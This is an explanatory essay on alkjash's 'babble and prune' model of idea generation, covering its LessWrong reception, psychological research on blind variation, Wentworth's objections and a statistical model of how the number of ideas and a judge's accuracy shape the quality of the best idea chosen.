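# Babble and prune as a model of generating and criticising ideas, and its use in alignment research

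## What "babble and prune" means and where it came from

"Babble and prune" is a model of how people come up with ideas. In this model, a person first produces many rough candidates with little checking (babble), then tests them and throws most of them away (prune). A writer using the pseudonym alkjash proposed the model in January 2018 on the internet forum LessWrong, largely as advice for people who cannot think of anything to say. Readers soon asked whether a whole community can have the same trouble, with criticism so severe that few people offer ideas, and some have asked this about AI safety research.

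LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2006. According to the EA Forum, a related discussion site, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 and used his old blog essays as its first content. He had arranged them in "sequences", sets of posts to read in order, and alkjash's posts on babble and prune also form a sequence. LessWrong's declared subject is rationality, which its users divide into forming accurate beliefs (epistemic rationality) and acting to achieve one's goals (instrumental rationality). The rationalist community is the loose network of people around LessWrong and a few related blogs. Its members care a lot about finding errors in arguments, including their own.

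AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of it appears on LessWrong, alongside essays on how to think. When users voted on the best posts of 2018, for instance, they ranked 75 posts in a single list, 20 of them about AI, and put *Embedded Agents*, an alignment piece by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, at the top. Advice about writer's block and a proposal for controlling advanced AI therefore reach much the same readers, who judge them in much the same way.

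### The two steps

Alkjash opened his sequence with *Babble* on 10 January 2018 and closed it with *Write* on 29 January. He approached the subject as a probabilist and, by his own account, an admirer of randomised algorithms, which make some of their choices at random. A common kind guesses at random and checks each guess quickly. After watching himself think, alkjash came to believe that his own reasoning was closer to this kind of algorithm than to the deliberate, orderly process people tend to describe.

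His example is choosing the next word in a sentence. In the first step, Babble, the mind uses "a weak and local filter" to generate many possible words more or less at random. This filter checks only whether a word is the right part of speech, has roughly the right meaning and fits the context. In the second step, Prune, "a strong and global filter" picks the best word, or at least a satisfactory one. This filter checks whether the writer believes the sentence with that word in it, whether the word has the right connotations, and whether the whole thought reads smoothly.

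Given the unfinished sentence "The committee found the plan", Babble might produce "sound", "reckless", "charming" and "thin", but probably never "Tuesday". All four adjectives pass the local test. If the committee didn't think the plan was reckless, only Prune can reject "reckless" for that reason.

Babble already contains a filter, and the two steps differ in how much they check. One commenter argued that any search through a space as large as the set of all sentences will look somewhat random until one understands it, and that the two steps may seem separate only because people are partly conscious of pruning and never conscious of babbling. Alkjash replied that this difference in awareness was essentially the main distinction, but still an important one. He wrote that people have little control over what comes to mind but a good deal of control over how tightly they prune it and in what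 direction.

He also wrote that a "stricter and stronger" Prune yields better work, but this phrase doesn't clearly separate a filter's strictness from its accuracy. Strictness is the share of candidates the filter rejects, and accuracy is how closely its judgements track the candidates' real quality. An editor who rejects nineteen in twenty manuscripts by drawing lots is very strict but has no accuracy. Strictness improves the output only when the filter has some accuracy, and when people complain of harsh criticism, it is often unclear which of the two they mean.

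The idea was not new. The psychologist Donald Campbell had published a similar theory in 1960, and a commenter under *Babble* remarked that five or ten posts on LessWrong and related blogs had already covered the idea. Hanson had used the word "babblers" on Overcoming Bias in 2017, though alkjash said he had not known of it. Alkjash mostly added a vocabulary. A reader who chose the post for promotion on the site gave the names as a reason, and preferred "babble and prune" to the drier "generate and evaluate".

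### Infant babbling

Alkjash took the word "babble" from the speech of babies, which he also used as evidence for the model. He wrote that infants start out able to produce every phoneme (distinct speech sound) of every human language, then prune away the sounds that their parents neither make nor respond to. He rejected the common view that infants learn to speak by imitating adults, badly at first and then better. He thought it likely that people learn other things the same way, since evolution tends to reuse what works.

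Research on language development supports only part of this. The starting point is wrong as a description of what babies do, because newborns make few sounds and their repertoire then grows. *Motor constellation theory*, a 2022 model of how infants acquire speech sounds, begins with a newborn whose limited repertoire includes crying and moaning. *Exploratory dynamics of vocal foraging during infant-caregiver communication* (2020) gives a similar timetable, with cries and short, quiet sounds at first, a much wider range by about three months, and well-timed syllables of consonant and vowel by seven. Alkjash did write about what infants are capable of producing, and according to the same 2020 study, a newborn's vocal tract can physically make a very wide range of sounds. But selection can only act on sounds the baby actually makes.

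He was more accurate about the direction of the later change. *Canonical Babbling* (2019) describes infants' perception and production as moving from universal to language-specific over the first year. An experiment shows that feedback also plays a part in this. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* (2022) recounts how researchers asked mothers of nine-month-olds to answer their babies' babbling at once, either with a full vowel or with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Other babies heard recordings of a mother's replies out of time with their own sounds. Only the infants who got timely answers took up the patterns of their mothers' speech, producing more full vowels after hearing vowels and more syllables after hearing words.

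That result supports learning by response, but it also counts against dismissing imitation, because the babies moved towards what they heard. The 2020 study similarly concludes from computer models of vocal learning that some combination of exploration, reward and imitation can reproduce what infants do. It treats the whole process as variation and selection, which is close to alkjash's general picture. The analogy therefore holds in a weaker form. Infants try out sounds, and the response of others affects which ones they keep, but they build up their stock of sounds while they are selecting from it. How a baby arrives at its first syllables doesn't establish how an adult arrives at a hypothesis, and the appeal to evolution's thrift is a reason to look for a common method but hardly evidence that one exists.

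### Two skills to train separately

Alkjash stressed that the two phases "can be independently optimized", so someone can get better at judging ideas without getting better at having them, or the reverse. He proposed improving Babble by sharpening the weak filter, so that better candidates come up, and by removing systematic biases from the generator, so that it draws on more of what a person knows. He counted the second as one of the things people call creativity, and suggested learning new words, reading outside one's usual subjects and building sentences in unusual ways.

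In *More Babble*, two days later, he applied a programming technique to thinking. To test one component of a program, a programmer replaces the other components with simple stand-ins. Writing a haiku or playing Scrabble similarly replaces the complicated everyday Prune with an explicit and rather silly one (count the syllables, fit the board), so nearly all the effort goes into generating. Reading and conversation do the reverse, because other people supply the Babble and the reader or listener only has to judge it. The post also describes the generator in more detail, as a random walk through linked words and concepts.

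A commenter on *More Babble* argued that Babble gradually absorbs whatever Prune keeps rewarding, until a skilled person produces good material without conscious checking. Alkjash liked this, and said in another exchange that useful filters do end up in the subconscious layer. If so, a person can separate the two phases during an exercise, but over years the filter helps to form the generator. In 2020 abramdemski (Abram Demski, of *Embedded Agents*) made a related objection in *Babble & Prune Thoughts*. He wrote that improving babble does not mean reducing prune, and that a person who just stops filtering may do well at first and then suffer a backlash, because they never dealt with their reasons for filtering. Alkjash agreed in general, and added that for him improving babble had often meant trying on a different prune, as poets do.

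### Who the advice was for

Alkjash described a common fault in which a person's Prune is far better developed than their Babble. He expected to find it in people who read and listen much more than they write or speak. They have spent years judging polished work that someone else had already pruned, and by that standard their own first attempts seem embarrassing or empty. So they stay silent, or think of a witty reply only after the conversation has moved on. His remedy was to take in less from others and relax the filter for a while, because he thought platitudes were better than silence.

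Alkjash gave the opposite advice to people with no filter, who he thought read and listen too little and should develop one. The advice in *Babble* therefore depends on the reader and is not a general case for lower standards. Replying to Demski in 2020, he wrote that his own prune had been "particularly pathological" when he wrote the sequence, so letting more ideas through had done him only good. Several readers recognised themselves in the description, but others did not. One reported reading more than he talked and having almost no filter. Another, Adam Shimi, recalled that every mathematics teacher he had before the age of twenty told him to stop following the first idea that came to mind. These are self-reports from people who chose to comment, so they are evidence that an overly strict filter is a familiar problem, but not of how common it is.

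### From one writer to a whole community

*Babble and Prune*, the introduction to alkjash's sequence, presents babble and prune as two gods, Artist and Critic, at war over the reader's mind. The second post, *More Babble*, says the proper place for this conflict is "within each individual" rather than between actual artists and critics. But alkjash also applied the idea to groups. *More Babble* praises teams whose members bounce half-formed ideas off one another and prune them together, and by the end of the sequence he was asking LessWrong's writers to stop opening posts with an "epistemic status", a line that tells readers how sure the author is.

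Some of his readers went further. Under the first post, a commenter asked whether anyone else worried that LessWrong was "particularly babble-unfriendly", especially to babble involving several people. Someone replied in agreement and mentioned posting more poetic comments in the hope of shifting the norm. Under the second post, another reader claimed that all of LessWrong trained people's pruning and did essentially nothing for their babbling. Neither this reader nor the first commenter offered evidence beyond a personal impression of the site.

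The phrase then became part of how LessWrong users described their own forum. Late in 2019 LessWrong's staff invited users to review and vote on posts from 2018. *2018 Review* lists *Babble* ninth of 75 posts, and fifth among those not about AI. The ranking is a rough measure of esteem, since 59 of 430 eligible users voted and the organisers trusted it only to within about ten places. The written reviews are better evidence. One reviewer considered "improving both the Babble and Prune of LessWrong" central to current goals. Another said that the need for both had informed the communal process they tried to support on the site. A third used the idea in research sessions, taking a lack of ideas as a sign that Prune was too strong. A dissenting reviewer accepted that most human thinking works this way, but called it "a pretty lame algorithm" and valued the post as a baseline to beat.

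LessWrong now has a topic page, *Babble and Prune*, which defines the phrase as a reminder that creativity and critical thinking are distinct and complementary. Users wrote the definition, which warns against judging ideas too quickly or harshly and against never examining them. The latest post filed there is from October 2025. Some posts are exercises for individuals, such as a series from late 2020 in which a user asked readers for fifty ways to send something to the moon or escape a locked room. Others discuss how people should treat one another's ideas or how the forum should run, including the staff's announcement of the 2018 review.

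Few of these comments mention that applying the model to a group changes it. alkjash describes a writer who privately produces and rejects candidate words, but on a forum one person posts an idea and other people reject it in public. Because readers can only criticise what has been posted, their strictness reduces the number of ideas only if would-be authors foresee the criticism and keep quiet, or tire of it and leave. The two-step model of choosing a word includes neither process.

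That extra step is the suppression claim, the view that strict criticism lowers the number or quality of the ideas people propose. The complaint about alignment is that its research culture rewards finding flaws in proposals more than making proposals. The two are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. Researchers might get more credit for refuting proposals than for making them and still make plenty, because they care about the problem or enjoy the work. A field that rewarded new proposals well might still get few of them if researchers dreaded the reviews.

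## How the model says ideas are generated

How much a community loses when people keep rough ideas to themselves depends on how people find good ones. If they find them more or less by chance, every attempt they don't make is a missed opportunity to find one. If they use their knowledge to guide the search, a few informed attempts may be worth more than hundreds of loose ones. Alkjash leaned towards the first view, and several of his readers leaned towards the second.

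### A random walk among concepts

In *More Babble*, alkjash corrected his earlier picture of the generator as something like a random word machine. A good random generator produces each item independently of the last, but he had noticed that the next word to come to mind is often a variation on the previous one, in sound or meaning. So he modelled the generator instead as a random walk on a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links. The nodes are a person's words and concepts, and the links can be rhymes, similar spellings, shared meanings or private associations. In alkjash's own graph, blood is linked to snow because the two words sound alike in Chinese.

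He borrowed the details from PageRank, a method of ranking web pages. PageRank models a person who keeps clicking links at random and occasionally jumps to a new page. A page's rank is the probability of finding that person on it. The generator similarly starts at one concept and moves to linked ones, following some links with higher probability than others. It passes what it finds to the filter, and after a while it stops and starts somewhere else.

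Alkjash's example is a game of Scrabble in which the player holds the letters J, R, K, A, X and N. The player sees an open M on the board and tries MAJR, MRAJ, MRAN, MARN and MARX, which is a proper noun, before reaching MARK. This sequence is the walk, since each string is a small change to an earlier one. The player then restarts at an open A beside a triple-word square. After trying NARA, JARA and RAKA, the player finds no word ending in A, starts again with the A inside the word, passes through ARAN and AKAR, and finds AJAR for 33 points.

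If ideas come from a walk, the shape of the graph limits which ideas a person can reach. Alkjash wanted every node to be useful and, above all, the graph to be well connected, so that a long enough walk would cover all of it and seldom repeat itself. The technical term for such a graph is an expander. In an expander, any set of at most half the nodes has at least h times as many links leading out of it as it has nodes, where h is a positive number that stays the same as the graph grows.

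The number of links between subjects affects how quickly a random walk gets from one to another. Suppose a person knows two subjects of 50 concepts each. Within a subject, every concept is linked to every other, but only one link joins the two subjects. A walker who picks links at random will need about 2,500 steps to cross. If every concept had one link to the other subject, the walker would cross after about 50 steps, although the person would know the same concepts. Alkjash described being stuck until an outside prompt brings up a set of ideas one already had, and took this as a sign of a poorly connected graph. Restarting the walk helps with this only if it begins in a part of the graph the walker has not yet reached.

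His evidence was introspection, but the comparison with PageRank has some experimental support. In *Google and the Mind* (2007), Thomas Griffiths, Mark Steyvers and Alana Firl showed people a letter and asked for the first word beginning with it that came to mind. PageRank, computed on a network of word associations, predicted the answers better than word frequency did. This is consistent with a random walk, but other retrieval processes could give the same result, and naming a word is very different from forming a hypothesis.

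### Generation as trained pattern matching

A commenter under *Babble* argued that there are too many possible thoughts for random generation to reach one that the filter would accept. He proposed that babble is the output of pattern matching, which improves with training, and said this was why neural networks had become good at producing babble. After reading *More Babble*, he granted that a walk along linked ideas was more plausible than pure randomness, but he still thought that learned patterns guided the steps.

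He also explained how the two accounts could make different predictions. If generation is a random walk, a person can improve it only by improving the graph, for instance by learning more and linking it up better. If a pattern matcher directs the walk, a person can also train the pattern matcher. Suppose that reading non-fiction mostly improves the graph and writing novels mostly trains the pattern matcher. The two activities should then improve a person's babble in different ways on the pattern-matching account, but in the same ways on the random-walk account.

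Nobody in the exchange tried to test this, and the result of a test would be harder to interpret than it seems. A random walk consists of a set of links and a probability of taking each one. Alkjash had allowed for unequal probabilities from the start, so practice could change the probabilities without changing the links. He replied that pattern matching seemed a better description of the bias he had in mind. After that concession, the two sides disagreed about how strong the bias is and how much of a person's skill it accounts for.

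They still differed over practice. The commenter suspected that thoughts form first and that a separate process puts them into words. If so, Scrabble and haiku train the wrong generator, and a person who wants better ideas should do something like freewriting, producing related thoughts quickly without judging them. Abramdemski later took a position close to the pattern matchers'. He wanted babble to be more like the output of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, than like random words, and he thought much of the skill lay in mutating existing ideas well. In a comment on his post, Adam Shimi quoted the mathematician Goro Shimura on his friend Yutaka Taniyama, who made many mistakes, but "in a good direction". Shimura tried to imitate him but found it very hard to make good mistakes.

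### Blind variation in psychology

Psychologists had been debating much the same idea for decades. Donald Campbell's 1960 theory has three parts. The first is that blind variation and selective retention, meaning producing trials without foresight and keeping those that work, is "fundamental to all inductive achievements". The second is that shortcuts such as expertise, which let people skip most of the trials, are themselves knowledge produced by earlier rounds of blind variation and selection. The third is that any such shortcut still involves blind variation at some level.

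A search is blind in this sense if the order in which it tries options is unrelated to which ones will succeed, so a blind search needn't be random. A ship's radar, for example, is blind because it sweeps the horizon in a fixed order wherever the other ships are. Alkjash's generator relies more on chance than a radar does, but it is less blind because it has a weak filter for relevance.

A defender of the theory can use Campbell's second claim to answer the pattern-matching commenter, since a trained pattern matcher is one of these shortcuts. But the third claim makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever someone shows that a search was guided, a defender can look for blind variation at a lower level.

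Robert Sternberg argued in *Cognitive Mechanisms in Human Creativity* (1998) that creative variation is sighted, meaning that people use what they know to head for promising ideas before any selection. Liane Gabora also objected to treating creative thought as selection. She argued in *Creative Thought as a Non-Darwinian Evolutionary Process* (2005) that selection needs several distinct candidates at once, whereas each thought changes the standard by which a person judges the next. On her account, a thinker usually has one vague idea and hones it by looking at it from different angles.

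Dean Keith Simonton, the theory's main defender, restated it in *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2011). He treated blindness as a matter of degree. Variation is more sighted, and less blind, the more strongly a person's chance of producing an idea rises with how useful the idea will turn out to be. He also denied that the theory rests on an analogy with Darwin, which weakens Gabora's objection. He offered superfluity (producing more versions than one uses) and backtracking (returning to an earlier version after a dead end) as outward signs of blindness.

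This answers Sternberg, but it concedes a good deal. A well-informed person who sometimes errs will also produce spare drafts and backtrack on some of them, so the two signs rule out little more than perfect foresight. Once blindness comes in degrees, what matters is how closely a person's chance of producing an idea matches its quality on a given problem, which probably varies a lot between finding a rhyme and proving a theorem. Gabora's point about honing one idea also still holds, and it applies directly to babble and prune, because alkjash's filter needs a set of candidates to choose from.

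### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, called babble and prune "a pretty lame algorithm" in a review. He said *Babble*, more than anything else, had convinced him to try to do better.

Wentworth made his case in *Problem Solving with Mazes and Crayon* (2018). The crudest way to solve a maze is to try every path. Most people instead prefer paths that point towards the exit. Computer scientists call this heuristic search, and Wentworth put babble and prune in the same class. Heuristic search is only as good as its rule of thumb, which usually relies on local information. If the true route winds about, heading for the exit is hardly better than trying everything. His alternative is to study the maze before proposing paths, and above all to look for bottlenecks, places that every solution must pass through.

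Suppose a maze has ten forks between entrance and exit, each offering left or right, and only one of the 2^10 = 1,024 sequences of turns gets out. Trying whole sequences in random order without repeats takes just over 500 tries on average. Now suppose the solver sees on the map that a solid wall crosses the middle, with a single gap that comes after the fifth fork. The solver can first find a way to the gap (at most 32 sequences) and then a way from the gap to the exit (at most 32 more), which lowers the average to 33 tries. The solver is still guessing, but within two small problems instead of one large one. If the gap is far off to one side, the usual rule of thumb of heading toward the exit would have led away from it, but heading toward the gap works well.

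The example leaves out the work of finding the gap. Wentworth conceded in *Mazes and Duality* that finding such a barrier may be as hard as solving the maze. The effort is worthwhile when someone has many problems to solve in the same maze, as people in specialised jobs do. He suggested drawing a path that ignores the walls and noting where it crosses them, since those places hint at where a barrier lies. A commenter on the 2018 essay objected that bottlenecks are easy to find in a factory or a slow program, because the steps are already laid out in order, but rare in a topology exercise. Wentworth answered that textbook problems are already stated in terms that keep the search small, so simpler methods are enough. His answer accounts for the exercise but doesn't explain how to find the bottleneck in an open research problem.

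Wentworth's strongest evidence is his own work in mathematics. He said that a person who tries to write a proof with no prior sense of why the theorem is true will produce "math-babble" and get no closer to a proof. He had done this many times, for weeks at a time, without success. He accepted that something like babble, with much more direction, helps to build the intuition. When a LessWrong user ran exercises in listing fifty solutions to a problem, Wentworth distinguished tasks where many answers work and are easy to check from tasks where most answers fail and it takes effort to tell which. A blank Sudoku grid has an enormous number of valid solutions, but a person who fills in numbers at random will probably get stuck. The organiser replied that a solver loads the constraints into memory and then babbles within them, so the basic mental act is the same.

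A commenter on one of Wentworth's later essays took this further, arguing that people find constraints by trial and error, so planning only moves the randomness up a level. This is close to Campbell's third claim. Wentworth replied that there are only two levels and that the solver alternates between them. Counterexamples show a mathematician which proofs can't work, and failed attempts at a counterexample suggest where a proof might lie. He agreed that random search may play a part at any single step. The disagreement is about where the improvement comes from. In the maze, it came from knowing about the wall, which gave the solver information about every route at once, so fewer than forty tries were as effective as five hundred.

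### The argument from dimensions

That exchange took place under *Everyday Lessons from High Dimensional Optimization*, an essay in which Wentworth gave the general form of his objection. Each thing a designer can vary is a dimension. With k options for each of n dimensions, there are k^n possible designs. Even a small footbridge has thousands of dimensions, so nobody will find a good bridge by drawing up complete designs at random.

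Changing one thing at a time and keeping what helps is much better, and bacteria find food in roughly this way. Wentworth argued that this method also gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. On a slope in n dimensions only one direction leads straight downhill, so a searcher who tries the n directions in turn wastes all but about 1/n of the effort, which is half of it in two dimensions and 99.9 per cent in a thousand. An engineer who works out which strut of a bridge keeps failing can change it immediately, while someone who alters struts at random will probably change hundreds of sound ones first.

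One reader objected that a small step in a random direction helps about half the time, however many dimensions there are. That is true, but the average improvement is small. Another reader worked out that it shrinks as 1/√n in n dimensions, so in a thousand dimensions it is about 3 per cent of the improvement from the best possible step. Wentworth agreed with the mathematics but said it applies only where the cost of a test depends on the distance moved. A bridge builder pays for each test, whatever the size of the change. Wentworth also agreed that random methods can work well when a computer can test huge numbers of designs cheaply and accurately, as in parts of chip design.

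Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to 'Peak' Fitness* (2023), however, reports research on how often bacteria get stuck when they evolve one mutation at a time. Some paths ended on low peaks, where no further step helped, but 75 per cent of the populations reached clinically relevant levels of antibiotic resistance. Having many dimensions may even help, since it gives a population more ways round an obstacle. The result doesn't support blind guessing, because selection gives feedback at every step. Wentworth had made a similar point about the evolution of the eye. He thought half-formed eyes mattered because their small benefits guided evolution.

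### Random ideas for alignment

In early 2023, Wentworth applied the argument to alignment research. Writing about AI tools for alignment researchers, he imagined a language model that would babble random ideas, but objected that the field already had plenty of those.

A commenter disagreed. Alignment is preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers have no agreed framework, and he thought they had plenty of similar ideas that they were fairly sure would fail. He suggested that the field might need wildly new, "randomer ideas" more than it needed a greater number of ideas, especially if people could test them directly or discard them quickly in discussion. The chatbots of the time gave him only slightly odd versions of existing ideas, so he wondered whether a crude method of combining words at random might do better.

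Another commenter replied that n yes-or-no choices give 2^n possible ideas, so for n above 100 nobody will get through them in a million years. The arithmetic is right, since eight billion people each having one new idea every second for a million years would cover only about one five-millionth of 2^100. The first commenter accepted this and said instead that he wanted a focused line of thought that starts from an unusual place. Wentworth said he cared less about whether an approach is new than about whether the researcher understands the problem's constraints. Among researchers who do, he prefers those with their own programme. He thinks a random generator fails because nearly everything it produces violates some known constraint. The first commenter withdrew his claim that Wentworth was basically wrong.

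The 2^n argument is decisive against a searcher who draws whole ideas uniformly, learns nothing from failures and can accept only one answer. Few people who ask for more babble have that kind of search in mind, and alkjash's generator was never uniform. Asking for stranger ideas is right only if existing proposals crowd into a region with no solution, people start new lines of thought elsewhere with enough knowledge to develop them, and bad starts are easy to recognise. Another reader's defence of the babbling language model fits these conditions. He argued that people tend to carry on in the direction they are already thinking, and that a loosely relevant prompt might let them turn more sharply while they still do the thinking themselves.

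Wentworth is right only if workable ideas are rare, a failed idea gives little information about where to look next, and researchers already know some true constraints. The last condition is the hardest to be sure of in a field without an agreed framework. In a maze, knowing that a wall has only one gap saves most of the search, but if the solver has misread the map and the wall has another gap, the exit may be on a route the solver never tries.

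## How filtering works and when more ideas beat better judgement

*Babble* modelled the choice among candidate ideas as a single strong filter. In *Prune* (2018), alkjash replaced it with a series of filters and argued that the main problem with the Prune process is that "it has too many layers".

### Gates in series

Alkjash compared Babble to a wild, dirty river and the filters to gates across it. The first gate is conscious thought, which holds back almost everything the subconscious produces and lets through only what meets a minimal standard of grammar and sense. The second is speech, where people stop themselves from voicing foolish or risqué thoughts. The third is writing, which he pictured as gold-panners picking a few nuggets out of what is by then a small brook. Writers have further gates, such as Strunk and White's advice to omit needless words, but these go unused because the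 writer has hardly any words left to cut.

Alkjash thought that ideas have to pass through too many gates and that each gate is too strict. If 99 per cent of ideas never get past the first gate, he argued, the later gates do too little to justify having them.

Suppose a person has 1,000 half-formed thoughts. The first gate lets 1 per cent of them into consciousness, the speech gate passes 20 per cent of those, and the writing gate passes 50 per cent of what the person says. The person therefore has ten conscious thoughts, voices two and writes down one. The pass rates multiply (0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001), so doubling any of them would double the output. But the lower a rate is, the more it can rise. Opening the writing gate completely would only double the output and opening the speech gate completely would multiply it by five, whereas opening the first gate completely could in principle multiply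 it by a hundred. This supports alkjash's advice to relax the gates one at a time, starting with the first.

A later gate can't recover a good idea that an earlier gate rejected. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 thoughts are good, and the first gate passes 1 per cent of thoughts regardless of quality. Even if every later gate is perfect, the chance of ending up with a good idea is only about 10 per cent. If the first gate passes 20 per cent, still regardless of quality, the chance rises to about 89 per cent, but the later gates must examine about 200 thoughts instead of 10.

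Mistakes also compound when every gate is fairly accurate. A good idea with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of three gates passes all three only about half the time. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine-learning work, applies the same calculation to a knockout tournament. If the best candidate wins each match with probability p, it wins all m rounds with probability p^m. A tournament of 1,024 candidates has ten rounds, so if the judge picks the best candidate in each match 90 per cent of the time, that candidate wins the tournament only about 35 per cent of the time. The paper calls this an idealisation, since the best candidate's chance of winning a match depends on its opponent.

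Alkjash's other remedy was to shorten the distance between gates. He mouthed or whispered his thoughts when he was alone, so that speaking to others only meant being louder. He thought the psychological distance from 1 per cent to 100 per cent was much shorter than from 0 to 100. He also recommended blogging, because a blog post is closer to talking than a book is.

### Four properties of a filter

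The gates and critics differ in more than how much they let through. People who speak of strong pruning may mean that a filter is strict, is accurate, acts early, or acts in public.

A filter's strictness is easy to confuse with its accuracy, because errors of judgement can make a filter stricter. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) analyses a filter that accepts everything scoring above a fixed bar. If its scores become noisier while the share it accepts stays the same, the average quality of what it accepts falls. But if the bar stays the same, noise also changes the share. If a perfect judge uses a bar that accepts 95 per cent of ideas, the accepted ideas are on average 0.11 standard deviations better than the whole set. If noise then reduces the correlation between scores and quality to 0.5, the same bar accepts about 79 per cent, and the average rises to 0.18. The accepted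 ideas are better on average even though the judge has become worse and rejected ideas worth keeping. An improvement in the average quality of a forum's posts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the forum has become better at judging them.

A filter can act while a person is still producing ideas or afterwards. A reader commenting on *Prune* quoted Keith Johnstone's book *Impro*, which recounts the poet Schiller's view that a creative mind lets ideas rush in before the intellect inspects them. The random walk gives one reason for waiting. The Scrabble player in *More Babble* passed through MRAN and MARN, which aren't words, on the way to MARK. A filter that rejected every non-word as it came up would have stopped the player from reaching MARK that way.

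A late filter can also compare ideas with one another, which a filter that acts on each idea as it appears can't do. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a language model judge 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, it gave both the same score in about 60 per cent of pairs and, counting a tie as half right, chose the better answer about 60 per cent of the time. When it saw the two answers together, it tied in only 4 per cent of pairs and was right about 81 per cent of the time. Some of these pairs were deliberately easy, and comparison helped less reliably when the judge had to choose among four answers.

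A filter's publicity depends on who sees its verdicts. Alkjash observed that people say different things when alone, with a confidante and with a thesis adviser. A public rejection may be no stricter or more accurate than a private one, but it can lower the author's standing. It also lets other people learn why the idea failed, so they needn't try it themselves.

An anonymous referee who rejects a paper after careful reading filters strictly, late and fairly privately. A colleague who interrupts the first sentence of a talk with an objection filters early and in public, and may well be wrong. People could call both harsh, but changing how referees review papers would do little to stop colleagues from interrupting talks, and vice versa.

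### The expected quality of the best idea

The value of a good filter depends on how many ideas it has to choose from. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (2010), Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich treated ideas as random draws from a range of qualities. They judged the process by its best result, because an organisation looking for an innovation would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one to 100 good ones. In their model, success depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, how much the quality varies, and how well people can tell which ideas are good.

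If quality follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a single formula combines all four. Let μ be the average quality of the ideas and σ its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Let n be the number of ideas and ρ the correlation between the filter's scores and true quality, so that ρ measures accuracy. The scores are jointly normal with quality, which means in particular that they rise in a straight line with quality apart from normally distributed noise. Let m(n) be the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the filter picks the idea with the highest score, the expected quality of that idea is

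μ + ρσm(n).

The highest of n scores is, on average, m(n) standard deviations above the mean score. But part of any high score is luck, so an idea that scores one standard deviation above average is on average only ρ standard deviations better than average. The top-scoring idea is therefore expected to be better than average by ρm(n) in units of σ. Landesberg states the result for μ = 0 and σ = 1. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that multiplying by the standard deviation and adding the mean converts it to any other scale.

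m(n) is 1.54 for 10 ideas and 2.51 for 100. Because the distribution is symmetrical, these values are half the average gaps between the lowest and highest draws listed in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). For 1,000 ideas, an approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24.

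A correlation is easier to interpret as an amount of noise. *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021) gives the conversion ρ = 1/√(1 + ξ²), where ξ is the spread of the judge's errors divided by the spread of true quality. The errors are three-quarters as large as the real differences between ideas at ρ = 0.8, 1.7 times as large at ρ = 0.5, and about 3.2 times as large at ρ = 0.3.

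The table shows how far the chosen idea is expected to lie above the average idea, in units of σ.

| Accuracy of the filter | 10 ideas | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

A good judge choosing from 10 ideas does about as well (1.23) as a mediocre judge choosing from 100 (1.25). A poor judge choosing from 1,000 gets only 0.97, and would need roughly 28,000 ideas to match the good judge with 10.

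Landesberg tested the formula outside the ideal case. The formula implies that a judge with accuracy ρ, measured as a correlation, captures a fraction ρ of the possible gain, which is the difference between picking at random and always picking the best. When an AI judge with a correlation of 0.27 picked one of four answers to each of 5,000 questions, it captured 21 per cent of the gain instead of the predicted 27. Landesberg attributed the shortfall mostly to tied scores, and suggested that unusual extremes and uneven noise might also contribute. Five other AI judges, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.70, captured from 19 to 69 per cent of the gain, each within about six points of its prediction.

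The same tests show that ρ is easy to overestimate. The main judge's scores correlated 0.47 with the reference ratings across all the questions, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Much of the agreement came from questions on which all the answers were good or all were bad. Similarly, a reader who reliably prefers a careful author's posts to a crank's may still be poor at choosing among the careful author's five proposals for the same problem.

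### When to babble more

The number of ideas and the filter's accuracy, ρ, have multiplicative effects, so improving one helps less when the other is low. Extra ideas don't help if ρ is zero, and a more accurate filter doesn't help if there is only one idea to choose from, because m(1) is 0.

Extra ideas help most when there are few to begin with. Going from one idea to five adds 1.16 to m(n), slightly more than going from five to fifty (1.09). So the advice to babble more suits the person alkjash had in mind, who reads a lot and says almost nothing, much better than it suits a group that already has a hundred ideas. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a simple upper limit on m(n) of √(2 ln n), which grows very slowly.

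Suppose a group has 100 ideas and a judge with ρ = 0.5. Finding 900 more ideas would raise the expected quality of its choice from 1.25σ to 1.62σ. Having a second judge of the same ability score the original 100, and averaging the two sets of scores, would raise ρ to 0.63 and the expected quality to 1.59σ. Adding the second judge gives almost the same result with 100 extra judgements, instead of 900 extra ideas and 900 extra judgements. This calculation assumes that the two judges make independent errors. The second judge adds less if both have the same blind spots, for example because they read the same blogs.

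Babbling more may also lower the average quality of the ideas. At ρ = 0.5, going from 10 ideas to 100 gains 0.48σ, so the result is worse if loosening the filter lowers the average by more than that. Asking for stranger ideas increases the variation σ and probably lowers the mean μ. Suppose stranger ideas are worse on average by half a standard deviation but vary one and a half times as much. If ρ is unchanged, the chosen idea will be better on average exactly when ρm(n) is greater than 1. This is true for 100 ideas at ρ = 0.5, or ten at ρ = 0.8, but not for 100 at ρ = 0.3, so stranger ideas help only if someone can recognise the good ones well enough.

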